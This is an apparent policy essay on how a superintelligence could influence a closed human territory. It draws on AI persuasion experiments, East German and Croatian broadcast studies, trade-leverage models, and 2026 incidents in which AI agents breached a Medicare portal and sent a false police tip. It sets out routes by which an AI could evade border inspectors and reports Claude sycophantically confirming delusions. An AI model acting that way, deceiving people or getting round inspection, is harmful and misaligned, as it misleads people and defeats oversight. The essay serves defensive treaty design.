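People already persuade each other, so it matters whether an AI does it better than a talented human. In December 2025, Argyle reviewed the British and election experiments in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* and called AI "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue. Neither study had tested AI against skilled humans.

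Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

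The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. Before the first experiment, they ran a tournament among 1,154 people from an online recruitment site and invited roughly the top tenth to compete; 87 took part. For comparison, they brought in 132 ordinary people from the same site. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues for everybody and were paid for about eight hours of research on them. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The top performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

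After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against it and read its instructions. They could also review their own conversations to see how much each one had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
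| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, which did slightly better than AI did across all three experiments. On the same basis, the debaters trailed by 6.0 pp before coaching. They may have improved a little, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

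No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Argyle's judgement was reasonable on the evidence available then, but it no longer holds for text conversations between strangers. The result may be different for spoken conversations, or for appeals from a friend or doctor whom people already know and trust.

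In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These are small sums, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than selling a family's land.

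### Holding the AI to human speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and took about 92 seconds to reply. Conversations still ran to about six turns, so each person read roughly 350 words from the AI instead of 1,900.

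The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with a margin of error from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. This result is the most directly relevant to a border, because inspectors can count words and hold back replies without understanding them. A limit on throughput, the amount of content a channel carries in a given time, can weaken an AI even if it argues better than anyone who might check its arguments.

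But the slower AI still moved people by nearly 10 pp. The limit removed about 30% of its effect and left it as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after weeks of preparation. A much tighter limit might not remove the rest. The leaflets in the 2025 experiments contained only 200 words and allowed no replies, yet they moved people by 6 to 7 pp. (The experiments used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough.)

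The researchers think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. The fast version made about 37 and the slow version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants marked the slow AI down most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned.

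The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, yet they did as well as the slow AI, which made 12. The researchers also changed the length and speed of the messages together. Shorter messages may have helped people because they contained fewer claims, or the 92-second wait may have given people time to think of objections. A treaty writer would want to know which explanation is right, since people would accept a delay more easily than a limit on what they may read.

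Participants could hardly tell when the AI's claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how much they thought the persuader had made things up. People in the territory could therefore not be expected to notice on their own that the AI was deceiving them, even if it communicated only at human speed.

The experiment also limited each conversation but not the number of conversations. An AI that kept to 55 words a message could still talk to everyone in a territory at once. In a territory of a million residents, that would be like having a million champion debaters who never got tired and all argued for the same side. A limit on throughput would have to cover the AI's total output as well as each conversation.

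### What is left after some months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, which was barely distinguishable from zero (uncertainty interval 0.4 to 3.3 pp). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another pound about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

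Most of the effect of one conversation therefore wears off within a year, and it seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after one month. At that rate, about 1% would have remained after five months. In the later experiments, about 15% remained, even though most participants were measured after more than five months. The experiments used different people and different models, but the comparison suggests that a small part of the effect may last.

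An effect that fades can still do harm if people vote before it does. A change of 13 percentage points that lasts a week is enough to win a vote held that week, and the result may last for decades. If residents had to wait six months between hearing the AI's case for land sales and voting on them, most of the immediate effect would probably fade, as long as the AI didn't try to persuade them again in the meantime.

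### Warnings

Warning people about AI persuasion might help them resist it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI. The warning said that people can instruct AI to persuade or manipulate, and that the AI may give only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 59%.

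Telling participants which side the AI would argue for had no clear effect beyond that of the general warning. A general warning would therefore be useful at a border, because people could issue it without knowing the AI's goal. The warning also had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted AI in general.

Merely labelling a chatbot as an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with 1,500 UK adults, on issues where AI had previously been persuasive. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone had already realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the researchers also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to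 hide its purpose.

That is still about as much as a leaflet achieved in the earlier British experiments. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election studies by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their ratings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it.

Warnings have not reduced an AI's influence when it flattered people instead of arguing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with an AI instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who did trusted the AI slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they had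 been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which their warnings did not change. Sympathy, unlike a political argument, gives a forewarned listener nothing to argue against. Warnings also made little difference in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. When the researchers told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored, 55.5% chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. A warning at the border might therefore protect residents fairly well from a campaign about land sales, but much less from an AI they turned to for advice or company.

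A warning may also lead people to dismiss good arguments. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning on contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they leave open how it would affect persuasion that helps people. If the AI had found a flaw in the town's flood defences, a resident who had learned to discount whatever it said would be worse off. Dai raised the same worry about filters, on a larger scale.

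### Contact that lasts for years

None of these experiments resembles living beside a superintelligence. The participants gave an AI several minutes of attention because researchers paid them to. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that most people would otherwise spend so long on a political conversation, and note that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Residents of a human territory might ignore the AI, at least on subjects that bored them.

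Other features of the experiments make the AI look weaker than it would be across a border. Participants had no history with the AI, while one that had supplied a valley's medicine for 20 years would have a reputation there. Researchers also assigned the position it argued for, but an AI acting for itself could choose the subject, the moment and the people most worth persuading. Finally, the experiments treated participants as separate individuals. In a town, someone the AI convinced would repeat its argument to others, who might trust it more coming from a neighbour.

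The experiments also don't show what happens when people talk to an AI regularly. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. After the second conversation, they would be 14 points from where they started. After many, they would be about 17 points away just after each conversation and about 7 just before the next, so the short-lived effects would add up to one lasting as long as the conversations continued. But people might equally tire of the subject or learn to answer the arguments, and then the effect would shrink.

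Researchers have only begun to collect evidence on how conversations with an AI change people over time. The *Talk2AI* dataset (2026) contains conversations with 770 Italians, each of whom discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with an AI in four weekly sessions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgements persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. Its authors call for studies lasting months or years.

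The largest gap in this evidence is that nobody knows how persuasive an AI far more capable than the models tested, all of which existed by mid-2026, would be. The 2025 trend of 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in training suggests slow progress, and people may have limits beyond which no argument moves them. But in the same experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 pp apart, so scale alone is a poor guide. A superintelligence might also find ways to influence people that don't rely on filling a conversation with facts.

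Experimenters can't assign people to spend a decade next to a superintelligence or within range of a foreign radio station. But geography has sometimes determined who could receive a station, much as an experimenter's assignment would.

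## Observational studies: broadcasts across closed borders and AI in everyday use

Communist East Germany fortified its border with West Germany so heavily that few people crossed it without permission, but most East Germans watched West German television, which was broadcast from powerful antennas along the border and in West Berlin. The area around Dresden, in the southeast, and part of the northeast became known as the "valley of the clueless" because people there could not receive these broadcasts. They lived too far from the antennas or behind hills that blocked the signal.

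Social scientists call such an accident a natural experiment. The hills kept West German television from reaching Dresden, whatever people there thought of the government. If the district otherwise resembled the rest of the country, researchers can attribute later differences to television, much as they could if they had tossed a coin to decide who received it. Simply comparing East Germans who watched with those who didn't would be misleading, since people who already disliked the government may have been keener to watch.

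Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, compared eight East German districts on two dozen characteristics, such as housing, income-related spending and crime, and on how people had voted in 1946, before television arrived. They found that Dresden did not stand out from the other districts. East Germans also moved across a county border only about once in 64 years on average, so few could have moved to get better reception.

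### Viewers who liked their government more

Kern and Hainmueller used a survey that an East German youth institute conducted in the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. The institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, who put anonymous questionnaires into a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts, where 65% watched daily.

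Viewers and non-viewers supported the government about equally, but people chose whether to watch, so this comparison could hide an effect of television. To remove the effect of those choices, the researchers compared districts and divided the gap in support by the gap in viewing. About 98% of respondents outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a gap of 66 percentage points. If average support was 0.14 points higher outside Dresden on a four-point scale, television would have raised support by 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points, among people whose viewing depended on where they lived.

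Young people who could watch West German television felt more attached to East Germany, believed more firmly in Marxism-Leninism and were happier with how the government used its power. The estimated differences ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 points, depending on the question and the method. Kern and Hainmueller put the average increase in support at 11% to 15%. Western governments that paid for broadcasts into communist countries had expected them to reduce support for the regimes.

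One possible explanation is that television entertainment made life under the government easier to bear. This seems likely because East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, and television raised their satisfaction with leisure activities by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The survey gave weaker support to the explanation that reports of unemployment and crime put East Germans off the West. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could have been due to chance.

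Applications to leave the country fit this explanation. Only some counties in the Dresden district could receive the signal. From 1985 to 1988, people in counties without reception filed an average of 6.03 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least partial reception. People could lose their jobs for applying, so it was a more serious step than answering a survey. The comparison covered only 16 counties, though, and they may have differed in other ways.

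The East German leadership gradually changed its mind about the broadcasts. In 1961, party youth squads had torn down antennas that pointed west. By the late 1980s, officials in the town of Weissenberg were pleading to keep an illegal satellite dish. They said residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. They had an obvious motive for saying so, but in August 1988 the leadership legalised almost all private dishes.

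An AI outside a human territory could have a similar effect just by supplying good entertainment. A treaty that banned political messages would not prevent this, and inspectors who asked residents whether anything was wrong would hear fewer complaints than before. It would also be hard to say whether the AI had harmed the residents, since they would enjoy their evenings more but perhaps have less interest in changing how their territory was run.

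### The protests of 1989

Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, found no evidence that West German television made the 1989 protests in East Germany spread faster or farther. Many writers have credited the broadcasts with helping to bring down the East German government, because they showed successful protests to people whose own news programmes ignored them. Kern tested this by matching counties that had no West German television with similar counties that had it. College students who watched it were also no more likely to have taken part in the protests.

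Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later repeated the test with police and secret police records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. They again found no effect, either before or after the Wall fell (*How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, Good Authority, 2015). In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff reached a similar conclusion about the June 1953 uprising, which observers on both sides had blamed on an American-run radio station in Berlin. Their results suggest that protest spread through personal ties instead.

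These comparisons can miss influence that people pass on. Suppose someone in Leipzig, which had a signal, saw a protest on West German television and telephoned a cousin in Dresden, which didn't, and both then went out to demonstrate. Television would have caused both to protest, but the researchers would see no difference between the two cities. The studies are therefore evidence that receiving the signal at home made little difference to protest, but they don't show whether the revolution would have happened if nobody in East Germany had seen the broadcasts.

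Inspectors who compared towns would have the same problem. If an AI persuaded a trader who then visited two towns, people in both would hear its argument, and comparing the towns would make the AI look harmless.

### Effects that appeared later

Until 1990, East Germans could see advertisements for West German goods but generally couldn't buy them. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) studied what East Germans bought once these goods were available. They calculated the strength of the West German broadcast signal in each municipality from the height and power of the antennas, the terrain and the curvature of the Earth, then compared the spending of about 9,300 East German households in 1993.

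People who had been able to watch West German television bought different things from people who hadn't, but didn't spend or save noticeably different amounts overall. For each extra minute a day that a type of product had been advertised in the 1980s, they spent 1.5% more on it than people in areas without the signal. By 1998, the difference had disappeared.

The advertisers were trying to reach West Germans, and East Germans who saw the advertisements couldn't act on them at the time. An inspector who studied East German shopping in 1988 would have concluded that the advertisements had no effect, because everyone was choosing from the same half-empty shops. Likewise, an AI could give people in a closed territory a taste for something they can't yet have, such as the AI's medicine or companionship. Inspectors might see no sign of this until the territory voted on whether to open its border,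 by which time it would be too late to use the finding.

Violence against foreigners rose sharply in the early 1990s. *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) covers 236 cases of murder, attempted murder and arson reported in newspapers across 215 East German counties between January 1991 and June 1993. The 25 counties that had been without West German television averaged 3.1 such crimes per 100,000 residents, compared with 1.5 in the rest.

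After accounting for unemployment, population density, the share of foreigners and the distance to the West German border, they estimated that television had reduced the rate by about 1.9 per 100,000. This reduction can exceed the average rate of 1.7 across all the counties because it is measured from the higher rate in places without a signal. A model designed for counts of rare events implies about 60% fewer crimes where people had been able to watch.

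The true effect could be much smaller. These crimes were rare, with none in about half the counties, and the estimate of 1.9 has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.1 to 3.7. The 25 counties were also in only two parts of the country, so some other feature of those places could explain the result. The researchers tested several such features, including the Nazi vote in 1932 and job losses after reunification.

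The researchers could not test why television would have had this effect. West German programmes contained almost twice as much about foreign countries as East German ones, and very few foreigners lived in East Germany, so television may have first made many people familiar with foreigners. If that is right, being cut off harmed people in the valley of the clueless, and it harmed the foreigners living among them much more. A territory that shut out everything an AI produced might lose similar benefits without knowing it.

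### Visitors had a different effect from television

In 1972, East Germany agreed to make it easier for West Germans to visit family and friends. It simplified the procedure further for visits to certain districts near the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it. The two groups had been similar before the policy began.

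Districts inside the zone received 13.5% more visitors and, in 1989, had 25% more days of protest. In the March 1990 election, the party that succeeded the communists won a 9.6% lower share of the vote there, and some of that gap lasted almost a decade. People inside the zone were also less inclined to think that a good citizen should be dutiful, a virtue the government had promoted heavily. The differences in attitudes were greatest in the age groups most likely to have West German friends and relatives.

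All the districts in this comparison could already receive West German television, so Stegmann measured what visitors added to it. A conversation over dinner with a cousin seems to have done what years of watching the cousin's television had not. Perhaps people trusted their relatives more than broadcasters, or perhaps they could ask about what mattered to them. (A visitor who stays for a week also can't be switched over to a game show.)

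A 13.5% rise in visitors is rather small to explain a 25% rise in days of protest. Stegmann found little sign that economic expectations, surveillance or a desire for national unity explained the result. He also drew 500 imaginary zones on the map and found that differences as large as the real ones were unlikely to arise by chance. Even so, the zone may have changed something besides the number of visits, such as how freely people spoke during them.

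If physical contact influences people more than broadcasts do, keeping an AI's machines out of the human territory should remove a strong form of influence, but it would not stop human visitors, who were the ones that mattered in East Germany. A woman who had lived for ten years among AIs could still visit her brother in the territory and sincerely tell him what they had taught her. A treaty would have to decide whether to restrict such visits, and East Germany's own restrictions are a poor model.

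### Serbian radio in Croatia

Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995. More than a decade later, people in some Croatian villages near the border could still pick up Serbian public radio, which promoted Serbian nationalism. The stations broadcast mainly to listeners in Serbia, unlike the loudspeakers that the two Koreas pointed at each other.

Many Croats listened anyway, because they understood the language. Non-political content mainly attracted them, according to the published version of the study, by DellaVigna et al. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, the earlier working paper by DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), reports that a portable radio picked up Serbian public stations in 16 of the 139 villages tested. In the 2007 election, reception raised the vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of about 7%. Villages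 with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have graffiti that insulted or threatened Serbs.

Stations officially meant to strengthen Serbian national identity therefore also strengthened anti-Serb nationalism among Croats. Hungarian radio, which few Croats could understand, made no difference to the vote, so good reception alone does not explain the result.

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated what share of the people exposed to Serbian radio changed their vote because of it. Turnout was 56.2%, so a rise of 2.26 percentage points in the extreme parties' share of the vote equals about 1.3% of all eligible voters. Villages with reception had 31.3 percentage points more listeners, and 94.3% of voters would not have chosen an extreme party without the radio. The share persuaded is then

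(0.0226 × 0.562) ÷ (0.313 × 0.943) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. The figure for listeners came from interviews with just 70 people in nine villages. If the real gap in listening were half as large, the share persuaded would double.

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers played radio recordings to 80 Croatian students. Some heard only Croatian radio, while others also heard Serbian public radio or a more neutral Serbian station. Both groups that heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, especially the public radio group. Their feelings about Bosnians and Hungarians didn't change.

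### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

The results for the students and the villagers agree on the main point but differ on the political consequences. In the laboratory, Serbian radio did not clearly increase support for extreme parties, and different parties lost support than in the villages. With 80 students and one listening session, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on voting. Hostility may also affect how people vote only after some time and a few conversations with neighbours.

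The contrast is greater with the AI experiments, in which people almost always moved toward the position the AI argued for. With broadcasts across real borders, East Germans became fonder of their own government, which West German broadcasters criticised, and Croats grew more hostile to Serbs after hearing Serbian nationalists. Part of the reason is that experimenters chose the subject and paid people for their attention, while East Germans could ignore the news and watch only the films.

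A broadcaster also can't hear its audience, whereas an AI in conversation can notice that an argument is annoying someone and try another, so it would probably cause less accidental backlash than Serbian radio did. It might still have unintended effects on the rest of a person's life, and experimenters who ask only about the assigned issue would miss them.

AI conversations made people more likely to sign petitions, while West German television had no detectable effect on protest in East Germany. Protesters there risked arrest, but signing a petition online takes a minute, so the petition results are a poor guide to whether an AI could start a revolt. Judging that would require measuring an AI's effect on difficult or dangerous actions.

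The results on how long influence lasts are easier to reconcile. Most of the effect of a single AI conversation had disappeared after 5 to 10 months. The effect of a decade of advertisements was still visible about three years after everyone in East Germany gained access to the same television, but had disappeared after eight. Longer exposure seems to have longer-lasting effects, which matters for any agreement that begins after people have already spent years talking to AI. The effects of the visits on voting lasted even longer.

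### AI's vocabulary

Nobody has found an AI equivalent of the "valley of the clueless", the parts of East Germany that could not receive West German television, because chatbots became available in most places at about the same time. Researchers have mostly had to compare the periods before and after chatbots were released, which makes it harder to separate AI's influence from other changes at the time.

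Vocabulary is an exception, because AI models use some words more often than people used to. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped. From the size of the jump, they estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

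AI influences scientists most directly when they paste its text into their papers. Its influence on speech is less direct. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues examined about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. After the release of ChatGPT, speakers used words typical of its writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous," more often.

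Some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts that an AI had helped to write, although that is less likely in a podcast conversation. Others may have picked up the words from colleagues without ever using a chatbot. The recordings don't show who had used one, so they can't be used to determine how much of the change came second-hand. Saying "delve" more often does no harm, but if a word can spread this way, so can an opinion. People who refused to talk to the AI could still pick up its opinions from people who had talked to it.

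### When people hand over their judgement

The AI company Anthropic has much better evidence about conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that talking to Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called all three "disempowerment."

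To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. One model first removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as coding requests. Another then rated the potential for each kind of harm in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs was rated severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up.

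Anthropic reports in a companion article that severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

Most of these conversations may have done no harm, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or later saying they regretted sending a message. They found such signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. If users elsewhere resemble Claude's, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day out of 100 million, a daily volume the researchers consider conservative for a popular chatbot.

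The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who ruins a friendship on an AI's advice may never return to tell it. But the study had no comparison group, so the figures could also be too high in one respect, as some people who developed conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement might have developed them without it.

The check on the classifier was also fairly loose. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases, which are the rarest. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the patterns.

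In the most common pattern, users arrived with a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, and Claude emphatically agreed. When they asked what to do, it told them. Claude did not try to persuade them, and the conversations show no hidden agenda. This pattern in everyday use resembles the result of the flattery experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI that took their side stayed convinced that they were right.

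Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still tended to approve. Ratings would therefore help inspectors find some of the messages users regretted, but almost none of the delusions. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people giving ratings may have changed too.

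When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. This is the most important finding for influence across a border because it concerns people who weren't in the conversation. Claude told users that a partner or relative was "toxic" or a "narcissist" after hearing only one side. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them, and users appeared to send them with little or no change.

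The people who received those messages might never have used AI. They thought they were hearing from a boyfriend or a sister, and made decisions about the relationship on that basis. If the sender lived outside a human territory and the recipient inside it, an AI would have influenced a resident through an ordinary letter from a relative. Blocking messages from the AI would not prevent this. Inspectors would have to know whether an AI had helped write each letter, and they might not be able to tell from reading it.

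### Three incidents in 2026

Some AI systems can also act directly on distant computers. In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

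The following month, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

In both incidents, in Australia and Philadelphia, the AI used connections that were already open, so a search of vehicles at the border would have found nothing. If a treaty defined entry only as bringing in hardware, an AI could reach a hospital's records or waste a detective's time without counting as having entered the territory. The treaty would have to say whether an agent enters the territory when it operates a computer there from outside.

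In the third case, people were in charge and used AI as a tool. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts connected with a Russian influence campaign. The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them.

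An AI with money could employ people inside a human territory in the same way. Inspectors who visited the office would find no robots or AI hardware, only local residents doing what looked like honest research. Interviewing the staff might not help, because they would sincerely deny any connection with the AI. Inspectors would have to find out who paid the rent and salaries.

Incident reports can show that something is possible, and usually who did it, more directly than a comparison of counties can. They give little idea of how often it happens, because they cover only cases that someone noticed and made public. In Australia and Philadelphia, noticing and publicizing the cases took months, even though the companies responsible had full records of what their systems had done. Inspectors in a human territory might never see the records of the AI whose actions they were trying to detect.

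## Economic models: how trade gives one side leverage over the other

In the 1930s, Nazi Germany bought food and raw materials from its smaller neighbours to the east, often for more than the world price. Both sides gained, but the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the trade gave Germany power over its neighbours, because they would have lost much more than Germany if the trade had stopped.

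In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman described two ways trade can make a country powerful. The supply effect comes from the goods it imports, such as oil for its army. The influence effect comes from the harm it could do to its partners by stopping the trade. Suppose the town that gets its insulin from an AI's factory outside the border also sells the AI copper. The copper helps the AI build machines, which is a supply effect, and the town's need for insulin produces an influence effect. A treaty that allowed trade only in harmless goods such as medicine would limit the supply effect but not the influence effect.

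If the trade is worth 100 a year to the town and 5 to the AI, both gain from it. But the town would lose 20 times as much as the AI if the trade were interrupted, so the town would give up a lot to prevent that.

Adam Smith expected free trade to avoid this problem. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) recounts that he thought trade would run through so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one. A territory that trades with a single superintelligence has only one channel, however many kinds of goods pass through it.

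Hirschman later criticised his own book in the essay *Beyond asymmetry*. He argued that a small country often works harder to escape its dependence than a large country works to preserve it, because the large country has other things to attend to. A town that depends on an AI would probably not have this advantage, because the AI could attend to every town at once.

### What a buyer loses when a supplier stops selling

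Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, gave economists a way to calculate the power Hirschman described. They measure a dominant country's power over another by the profits the other country's firms would lose without the inputs the dominant country controls, even after switching to the best available substitutes. This loss is also the most the dominant country can demand. A firm that would lose £10 million by being cut off will accept a demand costing £9 million but refuse one costing £11 million.

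The loss depends on how much the firm buys from the supplier and how easily it can buy from someone else. Economists describe the second of these with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If one supplier's price rises by 1% compared with another's, buyers reduce the quantity they buy from it, compared with the other, by about *σ*%. In a standard model, a bundle of inputs from several suppliers, with prices *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, costs

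(*a*₁*p*₁^(1−*σ*) + *a*₂*p*₂^(1−*σ*) + …)^(1/(1−*σ*)),

where the *a*'s reflect how useful each supplier's product is. Each term's share of the sum in brackets equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. If a supplier with share *s* stops selling, its term disappears and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of what it was. Provided that *σ* is greater than 1, the cost of the bundle is therefore multiplied by

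(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*σ* − 1)).

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression for the rise in the cost of a country's foreign inputs.

| Supplier's share of spending | Cost multiplied by (*σ* = 2) | Cost multiplied by (*σ* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.11 |

When substitutes are poor (*σ* = 2), the multiplier for losing a supplier is 10 if the supplier has a 90% share, five times the multiplier of 2 for a supplier with a 50% share. Each point of market share therefore matters more when the share is already high. Cutting a supplier's share from 90% to 80% halves the multiplier, while cutting it from 50% to 40% reduces it only from 2 to about 1.67.

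A firm can also replace foreign inputs with domestic ones, so the full measure of power gives smaller losses than the table might suggest. Suppose foreign goods make up 20% of what a territory's firms spend on inputs, and an AI controls 90% of those goods. With the values Clayton and colleagues use for goods, losing the AI's supplies would raise the cost of the foreign bundle by 58%, but the cost of all inputs by only about 7%. Profits would still fall by about 23%, because they are a thin margin over costs.

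The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as anyone wants at the old price. This is reasonable for a small country that can buy on the world market, but less so for a human territory whose own plant makes 10% of its insulin, since the plant could not increase its output tenfold within a week of the AI stopping deliveries. Clayton and colleagues designed their measure for the medium run, when firms have had time to adjust, and people with diabetes can't wait that long. An alternative supplier protects them only if it can expand quickly or if the territory has stored enough insulin to last until it does.

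### American and Chinese power

Using data from 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimated how much firms around the world would lose if the United States or China cut them off. Among the countries they chart, the United States has the most power over Mexico, and China has the most over Singapore and Vietnam. Finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's comes from manufactured goods. The charted losses reach about 15% of profits when the United States acts alone, 8% when China does, and 40% when the United States acts with its allies. Profits are about a fifth of income in their model, so the losses would be a much smaller share of a country's total income.

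The American coalition often supplies more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country buys from abroad. These services are hard to replace, with an estimated *σ* of 1.78. At that value, losing a supplier multiplies the cost of foreign financial services by about 8 if the supplier had an 80% share and by about 19 if it had a 90% share.

A new supplier with a 10% share can therefore take away much of the dominant supplier's leverage without gaining much itself. If the new supplier stopped selling, the cost of the bundle would rise by only about 14%. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system after Western countries imposed sanctions in 2014. The paper suggests that this helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat limited effect. The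 payment system is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Russia could also sell its oil to China and India.

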